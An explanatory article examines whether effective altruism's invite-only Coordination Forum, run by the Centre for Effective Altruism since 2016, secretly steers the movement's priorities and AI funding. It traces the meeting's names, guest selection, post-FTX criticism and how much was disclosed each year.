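# Does effective altruism's invite-only Coordination Forum secretly steer priorities and AI funding?

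## What is the Coordination Forum, and who is invited?

The Coordination Forum is a private meeting for a few dozen senior people in effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has organised it about once a year since 2016, under several names, and only people it invites can attend. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and act on the best ways of doing good. Its members put money and careers into global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risks (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). Many of them regard advanced AI as the largest such risk, and the movement has close ties to the companies that build it, as eNCA reported in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

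CEA is a nonprofit that runs EA conferences, supports local groups and operates the EA Forum, the public website where most of the argument about the meeting has taken place. It has no formal authority over other EA organisations. Most guests at the Coordination Forum do meta work, which means building or guiding the movement itself through recruiting, advising or fundraising, rather than working directly on a problem, such as by distributing malaria nets or researching AI safety.

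The two funders that matter here are Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy is the largest funder in EA and a major funder of AI safety work. It now operates as Coefficient Giving, as Transformer notes in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and it works with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put the two bodies' commitments to a single charity evaluator at $4.5 billion over three years. The FTX Future Fund was a grant programme that Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX paid for. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned because they could no longer process grants, as Beckstead, leopold and colleagues explained in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022).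 The collapse led many people in EA to ask who was running things, which made a closed meeting of leaders an obvious thing to scrutinise.

### Ten years, three names

In 2016, CEA invited about 100 people to the first meeting, then called the Leaders Forum, and 62 came. The programme had no particular theme. The next year, CEA narrowed the subject to the state of the movement: community health, strategy, and risks to EA. It shortened the guest list accordingly, and by 2019 it was starting from a list of 58 people.

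The kinds of people invited also changed. In *Mistakes we've made*, a page last updated in January 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) concedes that it came to invite people disproportionately from groups that work on global catastrophic risks or hold a longtermist worldview. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. CEA says it should have stopped using the name "Leaders Forum" once the guests no longer represented the leaders of the whole community.

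It did drop the name in 2020, when the gathering was called the "Virtual Coordination Forum", according to an earlier EA Forum wiki text. Sources disagree about the reason. *Meta Coordination Forum*, the EA Forum's current wiki entry, says the new name stressed "coordination and decision-making" over community leadership, and cites CEA's page of mistakes. But that page describes nearly the opposite purpose, which is to build relationships and stimulate discussion rather than make decisions on the community's behalf. CEA's account deserves more weight because CEA chose the name, although it is also the more convenient account for CEA to give.

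There is little public record of the next two years. CEA says it used the name "Coordination Forum" in 2020 and 2021. A commenter on the EA Forum later wrote that they thought the 2022 meeting was in July. Another reader, who searched in 2023, found references only to the 2019 and 2020 events.

Sources also disagree about when "Meta" entered the name. The EA Forum wiki editor who added a date chose 2022 but gave no reference. In November 2022, people were still writing "coordination forum", including a regular attendee. The 2023 organisers said their event was a successor to past "Leaders Forums" and "Coordination Forums" but differed from them in important ways, which suggests they were introducing a new name. CEA may have used "Meta Coordination Forum" on its 2022 invitations, but the name appears in public from September 2023.

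The 2023 meeting was the first that CEA announced in any detail beforehand. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* (Thomson, 2023) gave the place (the San Francisco Bay Area), the time (late September) and most of the names of the 43 people expected to attend. *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (Rodriguez, Thomson and Labenz, 2024) was a similar notice a year later, with about 40 people expected in California. According to *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (Solar, 2024), 39 people met near Santa Cruz.

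A meeting almost certainly took place in 2025, though the evidence is indirect. The EA Forum listing has no announcement or follow-up report, but it has four memos from September 2025 with "MCF 2025" in their titles. One is a survey of the effective-giving field from the charity Giving What We Can. The other three are from Nina Friedrich of High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers move into high-impact jobs.

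It is unknown whether CEA held a Coordination Forum in 2026. No announcement, memo or news report of one has surfaced, but CEA published so little about 2025 that this is only weak evidence that it has ended the series.

### What happens there

The fullest description of the older meetings from an attendee came just after the FTX collapse. In *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* (2022), Deogin asked who attended the meeting and what they decided there. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that it was a very loose yearly retreat. The last two he had attended were unconferences, which have no official agenda. Attendees wrote memos, put sessions on a shared schedule and worked out for themselves whom to talk to. Habryka thought the main purpose was to build trust and dig into hard disagreements.

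CEA planned the 2023 meeting more tightly. Guests filled in a survey and wrote memos beforehand, and the organisers used both to find disagreements that affected real decisions. Specialists gave talks on the main cause areas and took questions. The schedule included a session towards the end for ranking project proposals and assigning an owner to each of the best. Thomson stressed that the guests would not vote or adopt a common strategy, and expected the meeting to produce only "second-order tweaks" to plans people had made elsewhere. CEA also opened a survey to the wider community for about a week so outsiders could share their views with the attendees.

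In 2024 the organisers built the formal sessions around two themes, EA's brand and its funding, and encouraged guests to prioritise one-to-one meetings and private conversations. Solar reported that those meetings were among the things guests valued most, along with practical training in skills such as dealing with the media. Guests gave an average of 8.94 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend the event. A critic in the comments called such ratings useless as a measure of success, though they do show that guests liked being there.

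The forum's other regular feature is surveys of attendees. 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice organisation, ran them in 2017 and 2018, and CEA ran or commissioned others in 2019, 2023 and 2024. Most covered what kinds of staff EA organisations lacked, and some covered how the movement should divide its resources between causes.

### How CEA chooses the guests

The best account of the selection comes from 2019, when Max Dalton described it in a public comment after readers questioned the guest list. Dalton was CEA's interim director at the time of that year's meeting and became its executive director soon afterwards. Amy Labenz, who organised the event, drew up a longlist with suggestions from some outside advisers. Labenz, Dalton and Julia Wise, also of CEA, then marked each name yes, no or maybe, often with comments. Labenz made the final decision.

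The criteria had been loose, and Dalton expected the guest list to be "somewhat biased by our networks" and by CEA's assumptions about particular people and organisations. Dalton thought it fair to describe the guests as people CEA staff found it useful to bring together for a few days, and said the title "EA Leaders Forum" was probably a mistake. Dalton also said that readers had reason to be suspicious, because CEA had a history of promoting longtermism in "somewhat underhand ways". Habryka gave a similar account in 2022, saying that the criteria kept shifting and that a good deal depended on whom CEA knew well enough to feel comfortable inviting.

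In 2019, CEA had tried to state a principle for whom to invite. Aaron Gertler, who wrote up that year's survey, first said that the meeting was for people involved in movement building, but after talking to Labenz he corrected this to people who shape the overall direction of EA. One critic accepted this aim but pointed out that deciding who "shapes the direction" of a movement is a matter of judgement, which will depend partly on whom the people deciding know. Anyone could list the organisations that do movement building and ask each for a representative.

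By 2023, CEA explicitly aimed to invite a group "roughly representative of the meta work that is going on", with a fair split between areas such as fundraising for effective charities, promoting EA's general principles, and community building around existential risk. It consulted Claire Zabel and James Snowden, both grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, on the guest list and took suggestions from the first people it invited. Some guests ran meta organisations or teams, and others had expertise that CEA thought useful. Thomson cautioned that this was not a canonical list of EA leaders and, with FTX in mind, that an invitation was not proof of trustworthiness.

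The 2024 organisers reversed the order of priorities. They looked first for people who could make progress on brand and funding, while still aiming for balance across meta work. That brought in specialists who led no EA organisation, such as Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect (one reader thought a working journalist should keep more distance). An organiser explained that CEA had not selected people for how long they had been in the community, and thought it healthy to include newcomers. Selecting for usefulness is easier to defend than selecting for representativeness, and leaves CEA more discretion, because nobody can show that CEA has failed by counting attendees.

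The known guests in both years included people with a great deal of influence outside the forum. Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, and William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded the movement, were on both lists. Nick Beckstead, who had led the FTX Future Fund, was on the 2023 list. About a quarter of the guests that year kept their names off it.

### Who is missing

Complaints about the guest list began in 2019 with the survey. CEA had sent it to 56 people, and 33 replied. Six of them worked at Open Philanthropy and four at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk. None of the organisations that CEA named worked mainly on global poverty, and only two worked mainly on animals. One reader estimated that about half of the respondents were in London and another 30% in the Bay Area. A representative of Rethink Charity wrote that the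 charity and its associated projects, including the research group Rethink Priorities, had not been invited, though they had been in earlier years.

Gertler replied that several of the absent organisations had staff, board members or advisers who were invited but either did not attend or did not fill in the survey. He also doubted that staff at charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation would get much out of a meeting about the movement's direction. That argument is reasonable for a malaria charity but less convincing for Rethink Priorities, and CEA's later admission about longtermist groups largely settles the 2019 dispute in the critics' favour.

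The 2023 list drew different objections, mostly from people who run EA's national and city organisations. James Herbert, who co-ran the Dutch organisation, asked why a meeting about community building had so few people doing it on the ground. An organiser replied that CEA had invited several, including Anne Schulze. Herbert pointed out that Schulze co-directed Effektiv Spenden, which raises money for charities. The organiser then named Kuhan Jeyapragasan, and Herbert answered that Jeyapragasan had not run a local EA group since about 2021. Jeyapragasan joined the thread to describe more recent work with university groups, and agreed that it was quite different from running a regional organisation.

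Another regional organiser, Rocky, made the fullest case for inviting at least one person who ran a regional organisation, ideally someone nominated by the others. Rocky said that dozens of people now did this work professionally, heard from ordinary members every day and compared notes with one another. Their shared outlook was changing so fast, Rocky argued, that nobody who had left the work more than a few months earlier could speak for it. An attendee replied that several guests had done community building in the past or worked closely with people who did. The organisers acknowledged that they might have got the balance wrong, and Michel Justen, one of the three organisers, offered to send the guests a written statement of the regional view. This was much less than an invitation, but it was a real concession with the event only a couple of weeks away.

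A commenter also complained that they could identify only two named guests, Sjir Hoeijmakers and Jan Kulveit, with experience of community building outside the English-speaking world. About 40% of respondents to EA's 2022 community survey lived in countries where English is not the main language. The organisers did not respond directly to this complaint.

Animal advocates also argued that only one of the 43 guests, or about 2%, seemed to work primarily on animals. That guest was Lewis Bollard, who directs Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare grants. The figure is uncertain because only 31 of the 43 names were public. Another commenter replied that hardly anyone at the meeting did meta work for a single cause, and that CEA had also left out many people who build the AI safety field.

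Some of these gaps narrowed in 2024. That year's public list included Patrick Gruban of EA Germany, who had raised the regional complaint in 2023; Jessica McCurdy, who worked on university groups at CEA; Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities; and Karolina Sarek of the EA Animal Welfare Fund. CEA did not say whether the criticism had prompted any of these invitations.

After the 2024 meeting, a reader with years of experience in direct work objected that nearly all the guests did meta work or belonged to large EA organisations, although much of the good EA does comes from people in global health charities or biosecurity policy. Another commenter replied that this was to be expected of a meeting with "Meta" in its name. The critic answered that such a guest list would be reasonable for a meeting of meta workers, but that a meeting about EA's brand and funding concerns everyone those things affect.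 One of the organisers agreed that brand and funding directly affect direct work, but said CEA had picked the people who were working on those two problems. The organiser added that CEA had other events for discussing direct work, including the EA Global conferences and the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security.

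## What did critics claim, and how did attendees answer?

Complaints about the meeting's secrecy began well before FTX collapsed. In 2020, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer published an essay on the EA Forum arguing that the movement was becoming too like-minded to notice its own mistakes. In her view, the leaders of a few central organisations set priorities, gave out grants and hired staff, and favoured people who thought as they did. Others had told her they shared her worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. She pointed to the meeting, which she still called the Leaders Forum, as one sign of this hierarchy. It was selective, she wrote, and there were few reports of what happened or what guests decided there.

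A long essay discussed the meeting in only three sentences, but a CEA staff member who had helped run it replied. The staff member wrote that guests typically shared updates, identified problems and got advice, and that as far as CEA knew, they had never used the event to make broad decisions about EA. A sceptic answered that organisations would hardly bother to come if the meeting didn't affect what they did afterwards. The staff member agreed that it did, much as the EA Global conferences did, because people talked, learned things and changed their plans. 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy might each change their priorities, the staff member said, but there was no single set of priorities that everyone adopted.

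In 2020, CEA conceded that the forum had influence and denied only that attendees made decisions collectively. Many later defenders denied more. The weak part of CEA's reply is its comparison with EA Global, a large conference that anyone can apply to attend, because at a private meeting of a few dozen people, each guest gets far more time with the heads of large organisations, and outsiders are less likely to learn what changed those people's minds.

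Cremer later proposed remedies in an undated draft, *EA Structural Reforms*, which she circulated among funders after some said they wanted to pay for criticism of EA. She listed transparency about the "leaders/coordination forum", and about whom EA Global accepts and rejects, among the ideas she was fairly sure about rather than those that needed more research. She did not say whether she wanted names, agendas or minutes. This was one of her milder requests. The same list asked EA institutions to halve their reliance on EA money and to make funding decisions collectively, both within five years. When EA Forum users went through the list in November 2022, Jaime Sevilla liked several of the proposals but thought the Coordination Forum was far less important than the list implied.

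### The questions after FTX

The best-known challenge came on 16 November 2022, within days of FTX's collapse. Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin, was on the committee of EA Oxford and had received an FTX Future Fund grant that the fund would not list on its website. Futerman no longer trusted a small group of "broadly unaccountable, non-transparent people" to run so much of EA, and put ten sets of questions to them. In the first set, Futerman asked who was invited to the Coordination Forum, who chose them and how, what they decided, how the meeting affected the movement's direction, and why CEA kept the names secret. Futerman acknowledged that the secrecy might not be deliberate and that many of the questions might have innocent answers.

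Habryka, who described the meeting as a loose retreat, wrote that as far as they could tell "basically no decisions get made" there. This is a first-hand account from someone with little wish to flatter EA's leaders. In the same comment, Habryka called MacAskill's support for Bankman-Fried a straightforward mistake, and on their EA Forum profile Habryka now guesses that EA is doing large harm, with "no leadership or accountability" to fix it.

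Still, one guest sees only a small part of an event like this. If 40 people attend, there are 780 possible one-to-one conversations, and each guest can take part in only 39 of them. Habryka was also describing the unconferences of earlier years, before CEA added a session for assigning owners to projects. And the word "decision" can leave out informal agreements. If two heads of organisations agree over lunch to drop a programme, the programme ends without a vote at the meeting.

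Another part of Habryka's comment shows how easily an insider can miss informal influence. Futerman had asked which senior people were behind Carrick Flynn's 2022 congressional campaign. Flynn came from the EA community, and a group funded by Bankman-Fried supported him with more than $10 million. Habryka first answered in good faith that Flynn had acted mainly on his own initiative, not knowing that others had urged him to run. After talking to more people, Habryka edited the comment to say that several mildly influential members of EA had done so, and that there had probably been more social pressure than the first answer implied.

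Futerman made a similar point in a follow-up, asking how much the meeting affected the movement's direction even if the guests made no official decisions. Futerman also asked why the guests and discussions were kept so secret if the purpose was to build trust and explore disagreements. Habryka had explained roughly how CEA chose people but not why it withheld their names, and did not return to either question in the thread. Habryka's answer is good evidence that the forum is not a committee that issues orders, but much weaker evidence about its influence.

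### "No adults in the room"

In another reply, a user called Michael_PJ, who did not write as an attendee, denied that EA had a hidden leadership. Michael_PJ argued that people shaken by FTX were looking for adults who should have prevented the disaster, and had decided that "EA Leadership" must be those adults. In Michael_PJ's view, EA was many people and organisations doing separate things, with varying amounts of coordination. Michael_PJ described MacAskill as a philosopher who wrote books and said nobody had made him chief executive of the movement. Michael_PJ also called the Coordination Forum a get-together and said its guests had no obligation to be especially open about it.

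Several people objected. A user called pseudonym pointed out that the event used to be called the "leaders forum" and that its description referred to leaders and experienced staff from established organisations. Stefan Schubert noted that CEA could keep people out of EA Global and off the EA Forum, the movement's most important conference and website. Charlie Guthmann thought the lack of formal titles was convenient for prominent people, who had control in practice but could always say they held no official position. Michael_PJ called pseudonym's comment excellent and was no longer sure what to think.

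The objectors were right that power doesn't require a chief executive. Michael_PJ was also right that "EA leadership" is often too vague to be useful, since the people who praised Bankman-Fried in public were not always the people who handled his grants. Guthmann suggested a better approach, comparing people's power by how much attention their posts get, how often they speak for EA in the media, how much money they control and how much they direct organisations. Michael_PJ welcomed the idea. By those measures the critics had a reasonable case about CEA and the large funders, but hardly any of their evidence was about the meeting. CEA would control admission to EA Global even if it didn't hold a retreat.

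The same is true of the longest statement of the general charge, *Doing EA Better* (2023). About ten anonymous members of the movement wrote its more than 20,000 words, and they had finished most of it before FTX collapsed. They called EA's decision-making "oligarchic, opaque, and unaccountable" and thought power lay in Open Philanthropy's money, admission to EA Global, dealings with the media, boards made up of the same few people, and the friendships and romances among senior figures.

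The Coordination Forum comes up in the long list of suggested reforms at the end, not in that inventory. There, in a line that closely follows Cremer's, the group asked for more transparency about "Leaders/coordination forums". It also suggested, more tentatively, that grantmakers publish the minutes of their meetings, but did not ask for minutes of the Forum. *Doing EA Better* therefore supports the claim that a few people hold a great deal of power in EA, but it is not an exposé of the meeting.

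### The private Slack group

The meeting then became mixed up with a private group on Slack, a workplace chat service. Soon after Futerman's post, Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported in the New Yorker that a small, invitation-only group of senior EA figures met every year and had also discussed threats to the movement's reputation in the Slack group. In July 2022, four months before FTX failed, someone warned the Slack group that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried, and that his reputation, which was closely tied to EA's, might get much worse. One participant said the warning drew surprisingly little response, mostly thanks for the information. MacAskill told the magazine he did not recall seeing it.

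The yearly gathering was almost certainly the Coordination Forum. But a message in the chat group is not evidence that people discussed it at the retreat, even if many of the same people belong to both. If the commenter who placed the 2022 meeting in July remembered correctly, the warning and the meeting came close together, so guests may well have talked about the warning in person, though nobody has publicly said that they did.

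On the EA Forum, much of the argument was about whether anyone should have leaked the messages. Defenders of discretion said that leaks make people guarded and less honest, and that leaders need somewhere to try out ideas without criticism from the whole community. They also complained that the public saw only the lines that a source chose to pass on and a journalist chose to print. One of them made an exception for members who were themselves plotting violence or implicated in serious financial crime. The leaked warning was close to that exception because it concerned a possible crime by one of the movement's largest donors, though not by the people in the chat.

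The critics were uncomfortable that leaders who preached honesty and integrity were meeting in secret to discuss whether other people would make them look bad. When a defender warned against making every conversation public, one critic replied that they were asking only for the names of the people in the Slack group and at the Coordination Forum. The critic argued that members of a movement can't push for change if they don't know who to push. The defender acknowledged having argued against a broader request and was undecided about this one.

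The critics had the stronger argument. Confidentiality helps people speak frankly, which is a reason to keep what they say private but a much weaker reason to hide that they attended. Exceptions might be justified for guests with sensitive jobs. CEA moved in the critics' direction the following September, when *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* named most of the guests as part of what CEA called its efforts to be more transparent.

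### Warnings about Bankman-Fried

A more serious accusation followed in March 2023, when TIME reported that people had repeatedly warned EA leaders from 2018 onwards that Bankman-Fried was unethical and duplicitous as head of Alameda Research, his crypto trading firm (Alter, 2023). The leaders apparently dismissed the warnings and later took tens of millions of dollars from his charitable fund for EA causes. TIME's sources said the warnings reached MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, among others. The reporting drew on interviews with seven people and documents from the time, so the claim that some leaders received warnings is well supported. It is less clear how specific the warnings were and what each leader made of them.

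Calls for an independent investigation followed. The best-placed person to make one was Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned in 2023 from the US board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), Kagan attributed the resignation to significant disagreements with the board and EA's leaders, particularly over how they had acted before and after the FTX crisis. Kagan described Effective Ventures' investigation as narrow and mostly about the charity's legal exposure, and said the charity had not published most of the results. Kagan wanted outsiders to examine the mistakes people in EA had made in dealing with FTX and publish their findings, and wanted EA to make clear who, if anyone, led it and what they were responsible for.

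Kagan considers CEA the obvious choice to take on this work, but suggests that Coordination Forum attendees, leaders of other EA organisations and some people at Open Philanthropy would also be well suited. That is a generous view of the attendees, because the 2023 guest list included MacAskill and Beckstead, who would be among the first people an investigator would want to interview.

Rob Bensinger, who had been asking why nobody had investigated, then passed on an explanation from an unnamed person involved in EA's response to the collapse. The source said that everyone had been very busy, lawyers were telling people not to talk, and a court might subpoena whatever an investigator learned. People were also bound by old promises of confidentiality, including those from meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets guests repeat what they heard but not who said it. Many leaders thought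 they already knew what had happened and didn't find it very interesting. The source did not think they were trying to protect reputations. This account is second-hand and comes from someone close to the people under criticism, but the practical obstacles are easy to believe. It is unclear which meetings the source meant, but the account shows that confidentiality promises made to help people speak freely in private meetings can later stop them from explaining what they knew.

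One commenter doubted that an investigation would be worth the effort, arguing that rumours are a poor defence against fraud however well people pass them on, and that EA would do better to study public companies' financial controls. Habryka replied that leaders were still planning to rely on rumours, and that a careful account of how this had failed with FTX might persuade them to stop. Another commenter objected to the word "rumour", because former colleagues had reported serious dishonesty they had witnessed.

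The case for an investigation is strong, but it doesn't depend on the Coordination Forum. The warnings that TIME described reached leaders in personal conversations, and the one from July 2022 reached them on Slack. No public evidence shows that anyone raised these warnings at the forum, or that attendees there agreed to ignore them.

### Did anyone say that the meeting allocates AI money?

No critic appears to have claimed outright that the forum secretly steers priorities and AI funding, but a reader could easily infer it from the milder complaints. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Leaders Forum* wiki entry described an event meant to improve coordination among thought leaders, heads of organisations and "major donors". A CEA staff member accepted that Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, might change its priorities after attending. Until 2023, outsiders knew little about who else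 attended.

The critics who discussed money focused on donors rather than the Forum. In Deogin's thread, Linda Linsefors traced power in EA to reputation, control of shared services such as EA Global and, above all, the few very rich donors who provide most of the funding. *Doing EA Better* suggested that EA cares so much about AI because people who made their fortunes in computing find it the most interesting threat, and those who depend on their money have reasons to agree. Whether or not that explanation is fair, it doesn't depend on donors attending a retreat. Linking it to the Forum would require evidence of a grant or budget that changed because of a conversation among the guests, and none of these critics provided any.

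## How much has CEA disclosed?

CEA published more about the 2023 meeting than about any other, and it has published less each year since. Most of what outsiders learned about the earlier meetings came from surveys of the guests. 80,000 Hours released the August 2017 results as *Survey of leaders in the EA community* and followed them with a survey on staffing gaps in 2018. According to the EA Forum wiki, guests took a survey at every meeting, but only some of the results are public.

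The least information is available about the meetings from 2020 to 2022. Even the July date for the 2022 meeting is a guess by Max Dalton, who had led CEA and was advising on the 2023 event.

| Meeting | Detailed notice beforehand | Guests named | Survey of guests | Guests' memos | Account of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No | No | None known | None known | None known |
| 2017–2018 | No | No | Yes, from 80,000 Hours | None known | None known |
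| 2019 | No | No, but CEA listed most respondents' employers | Yes, 33 replies | None known | A few workshop ideas, in comments |
| 2020–2022 | No | No | No full write-up known | None known | None known |
| 2023 | Yes | 31 of 43 expected | Yes, 41 replies | At least three | Promised project list, later dropped |
| 2024 | Yes, the same week | 31 of 39 | Yes, 25 replies | Four | Short summary |
| 2025 | None known | None known | None known | At least five | None known |

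### The 2019 dispute

CEA published its survey of the 2019 invitees that November, a few months after the meeting. CEA listed 13 organisations where respondents worked, but this was not a guest list, because some respondents hadn't attended the meeting and some guests hadn't answered the survey. A reader asked whether CEA had invited nine other organisations, including the charity evaluator GiveWell and the think tank CSET, and if not, why not.

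People from LessWrong and Rethink Charity replied that CEA hadn't invited them. Gertler, who had written up the survey, declined to answer for the other organisations. Gertler explained that some worked mostly outside EA, in circles where the movement had a mixed reputation, and might not want a public link to it. If CEA confirmed some organisations and stayed silent about others, readers could work out which ones wanted privacy.

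A critic thought CEA was giving up a lot of transparency for very little. The critic said that nearly all of the nine organisations worked openly within EA, that outsiders hardly read the EA Forum, and that an invitation to an event would shock nobody. The critic wondered whether CEA had given its real reason, and argued that it should either keep such a meeting secret or disclose it fully, instead of the "unsatisfying middle ground with some trappings of transparency" it had chosen.

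Gertler insisted that the reason was real. The original plan was to go through the list answering yes or no, but one of the organisations asked CEA not to. CEA also worried that readers would give too much weight to a guest list it had put together fairly informally. Still, Gertler could see how CEA had ended up in an awkward position.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that had taken part, defended partial disclosure. They wrote that it would be a shame if CEA stopped sharing interesting findings because it couldn't share everything. They thought organisations could reasonably differ in how closely they wanted the public to associate them with EA, and that MIRI would be foolish to shun everyone more cautious than itself. The staff member hadn't attended and didn't claim to know whether CEA had got the balance right in this case.

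Partial disclosure is better than none, but one organisation's request was a poor reason to stay silent about the other eight. Gertler's worry applies when CEA answers yes or no to a reader's list. It mostly disappears if CEA asks every guest for permission and names those who agree, because outsiders can't tell who refused from who wasn't there. CEA adopted this approach four years later.

CEA also withheld guests' answers to a form, filled in at the end of the 2019 meeting, that asked what they planned to do as a result of it. Gertler said several answers clearly followed from the discussions, but gave no details because the guests hadn't expected CEA to share them. Gertler did share some popular ideas from a workshop, such as thanking people more often and profiling those who did valuable work outside biosecurity and AI, but one reader found these vague. Critics could have learned more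 about the meeting's influence from an anonymous summary of the forms than from a guest list.

### What changed in 2023

*Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2023* was franker than anything CEA had published about the meeting before. It named 31 guests, and CEA later added at least one more. The organisers admitted that the event might further entrench the guests' positions in EA. They thought outsiders could easily overestimate its importance, but conceded that "it might be in our interests to downplay its importance" to attract less scrutiny.

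Afterwards, CEA collected its posts about the event in a series, *Meta Coordination Forum 2023*. The posts covered the guests' answers to a survey, the projects they had suggested, the views of 19 AI safety experts, and a survey of the wider community. One guest thought the questions in the guests' survey were badly framed and doubted that the results would help anyone understand their views.

The community survey drew only 36 responses. Michel Justen cautioned that they were probably not representative, because CEA had advertised the survey only in the announcement, and wished the team had publicised it more. Respondents moderately supported the statement that EA's thought leaders and organisations should be more transparent, with 32 people rating it 5.1 out of 7 on average. Support in the whole community may be lower, since people who fill in a form about a closed meeting probably care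 more than most about transparency. The statement was also about EA leaders in general rather than this event.

Several respondents wanted organisations to explain their strategies and say who made decisions. Two wanted major funders to explain their priorities, and two suggested elections for some leadership positions. CEA sent the guests a summary shortly before they met. A reader later asked about plans to address the concerns and was told that any would come from the people and organisations working in each area.

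CEA did not publish the document that would have revealed the most about the results. In the announcement, it had promised a list of projects that nobody had taken on, so that outsiders could pick them up. CEA later planned to expand this into a summary of the closing session, "Who owns the ball?", which would also cover projects that had owners. On 4 December 2023, it cancelled the summary because the earlier posts had received little attention, the organisers would need to check with project owners what they were happy to share, and the team was busy with another event.

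The first reason is true but partly CEA's own doing. The write-up of the guests' survey drew a single comment on the EA Forum, but a CEA staff member acknowledged that CEA had released it just before an EA Global conference and hadn't shared it anywhere else. Readers were interested in some of the material, since an estimate of EA's growth that Angelina Li wrote for the meeting drew 18 comments. The second reason is fair for projects with owners, but CEA had originally promised a list of projects without owners. Lack of time is easy to believe. Even so, the guests' survey and the list of suggested projects both dated from before the meeting, so outsiders never learned which projects the guests took on.

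### Less in 2024, and little since

CEA announced the 2024 meeting the week it took place and did not survey the community first. An organiser later said this was deliberate, because CEA staff and the guests already heard a lot from the community, but wasn't confident it was the right decision.

*Meta Coordination Forum 2024*, CEA's summary, was much shorter than the previous year's series. It listed new funding leads, plans for joint projects and a greater willingness to speak in public, without naming the people or organisations involved. One reader thanked CEA for the summary but wished it were as detailed as the previous year's series. Rethink Priorities' survey of guests, *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, came out more than four months after the meeting, following at least two reminders from CEA.

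CEA also said it would follow up with the guests after six months to assess longer-term outcomes. That would have been in spring 2025, but the EA Forum page for the meeting listed no results in August 2026. CEA hadn't promised to publish any, so it may have done the follow-up and kept the answers private, as it did with the forms in 2019.

Guests published more about the 2025 meeting than CEA did. One of Nina Friedrich's three memos, *More sharing of top candidates*, urged organisations to pass on the names of strong applicants they had turned down. MacAskill based *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025) on a memo for the meeting. It argues that EA should work on a much wider range of problems that advanced AI will raise, and it drew 81 comments, more than any of CEA's posts about the meetings. Each memo shows what one guest argued, but not how the others responded. Guests also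 choose what to publish, so the most sensitive proposals are the least likely to appear. Neither CEA nor any guest is known to have published anything for 2026.

### Should guests be able to hide their names?

Guy Raveh objected in both 2023 and 2024 to leaving guests unnamed. Raveh argued that people shouldn't direct important decisions "from the shadows", even if they would prefer to, and that the recent scandals had shown how much oversight mattered. In the 2023 exchange, Stephen Clare said that the benefits of transparency were real but fairly small, and that some guests might have strong personal reasons for privacy. Vaidehi Agarwalla suggested one such reason: after FTX, a public link to EA could hurt a guest's reputation and make it harder to work with people outside the movement. Raveh answered that such a guest could choose not to attend.

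The argument resumed under the 2024 announcement by Rodriguez and colleagues. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued that some guests would stay away if CEA insisted on naming them. Raveh replied that people should shape EA only if they accepted scrutiny of their leadership. Nanda answered that excluding such guests would only mildly inconvenience them, since much of their influence on EA came from what they did elsewhere. He also asked which scandals a list of names would have prevented.

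Owen Cotton-Barratt took a position between the two. Cotton-Barratt argued that scandals generally do have something to do with a lack of transparency, because with more of it people would have noticed the problems earlier. Cotton-Barratt thought a guest list wouldn't help in most cases but might in some, for example if EA culture was promoting a particular lifestyle choice and the owner of the industry's biggest manufacturer turned out to have been attending core EA events.

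That is the best case for publishing names, and it applies equally to a guest with a large stake in an AI company. Nanda was right that a guest list would not have stopped FTX, whose founder's ties to EA were public. But if the meeting adds so little to anyone's influence, EA also loses little when a few people don't attend. OllieBase, a CEA staff member, gave a better defence by saying that some of these people had valuable input and the meeting would be worse without them. Outsiders can't check this without knowing who those people are. OllieBase also offered to explain the benefits of being named to guests when they next accepted an invitation, but without a public list for 2025, outsiders can't tell whether this worked.

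CEA could describe the unnamed guests without identifying them. It came close in 2019, when it disclosed that three survey respondents didn't work for an EA organisation but were large donors or advisers to at least one. It gave no such breakdown in its 2023 and 2024 announcements, so outsiders can't tell whether the unnamed guests are people protecting jobs outside EA or donors whose money the other guests hope to receive.

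### Who can hold the guests to account?

Even if CEA named everyone, the guests would not have to answer to the community. Names let outsiders look for conflicts of interest and put questions to particular people, who can ignore the questions. The guests also make no joint decision that anyone could overrule. The managers, board and donors of each guest's own organisation are the ones who can reverse a plan or dismiss the person behind it. CEA can stop inviting someone, but it can't dismiss them from another organisation.

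In the thread that Deogin started, Michael_PJ complained that "EA Leadership" identifies nobody with a responsibility to the questioner. This is fair for many guests but less so for CEA. A commenter on *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, a statement of CEA's strategy, argued that CEA's activities are services to the community. On this view, the community should judge CEA by how well it serves them, as people judge the charity GiveDirectly by how well it serves the poor households it gives cash to. This is a sensible standard, but it gives the community no way to enforce it, just as GiveDirectly's recipients have no way to dismiss its managers.

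Readers of the 2023 announcement proposed several ways to give outsiders more say. Agarwalla wanted a continuing dialogue between leaders and ordinary members to inform the agenda of the leaders' meeting. Nathan Young suggested inviting a few randomly chosen members for part of the event, though he wasn't sure it was a good idea. James Herbert suggested that community builders who received grants could elect one or two guests, or that CEA could pick them at random.

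Ben West replied to Agarwalla that CEA's recent large projects had all involved interviews with users, surveys or both. Michael Plant pointed out that feedback gives people less of a say than joining the conversation or voting. By that measure, CEA offered the community the weakest kind of say in 2023, and it dropped the survey a year later.

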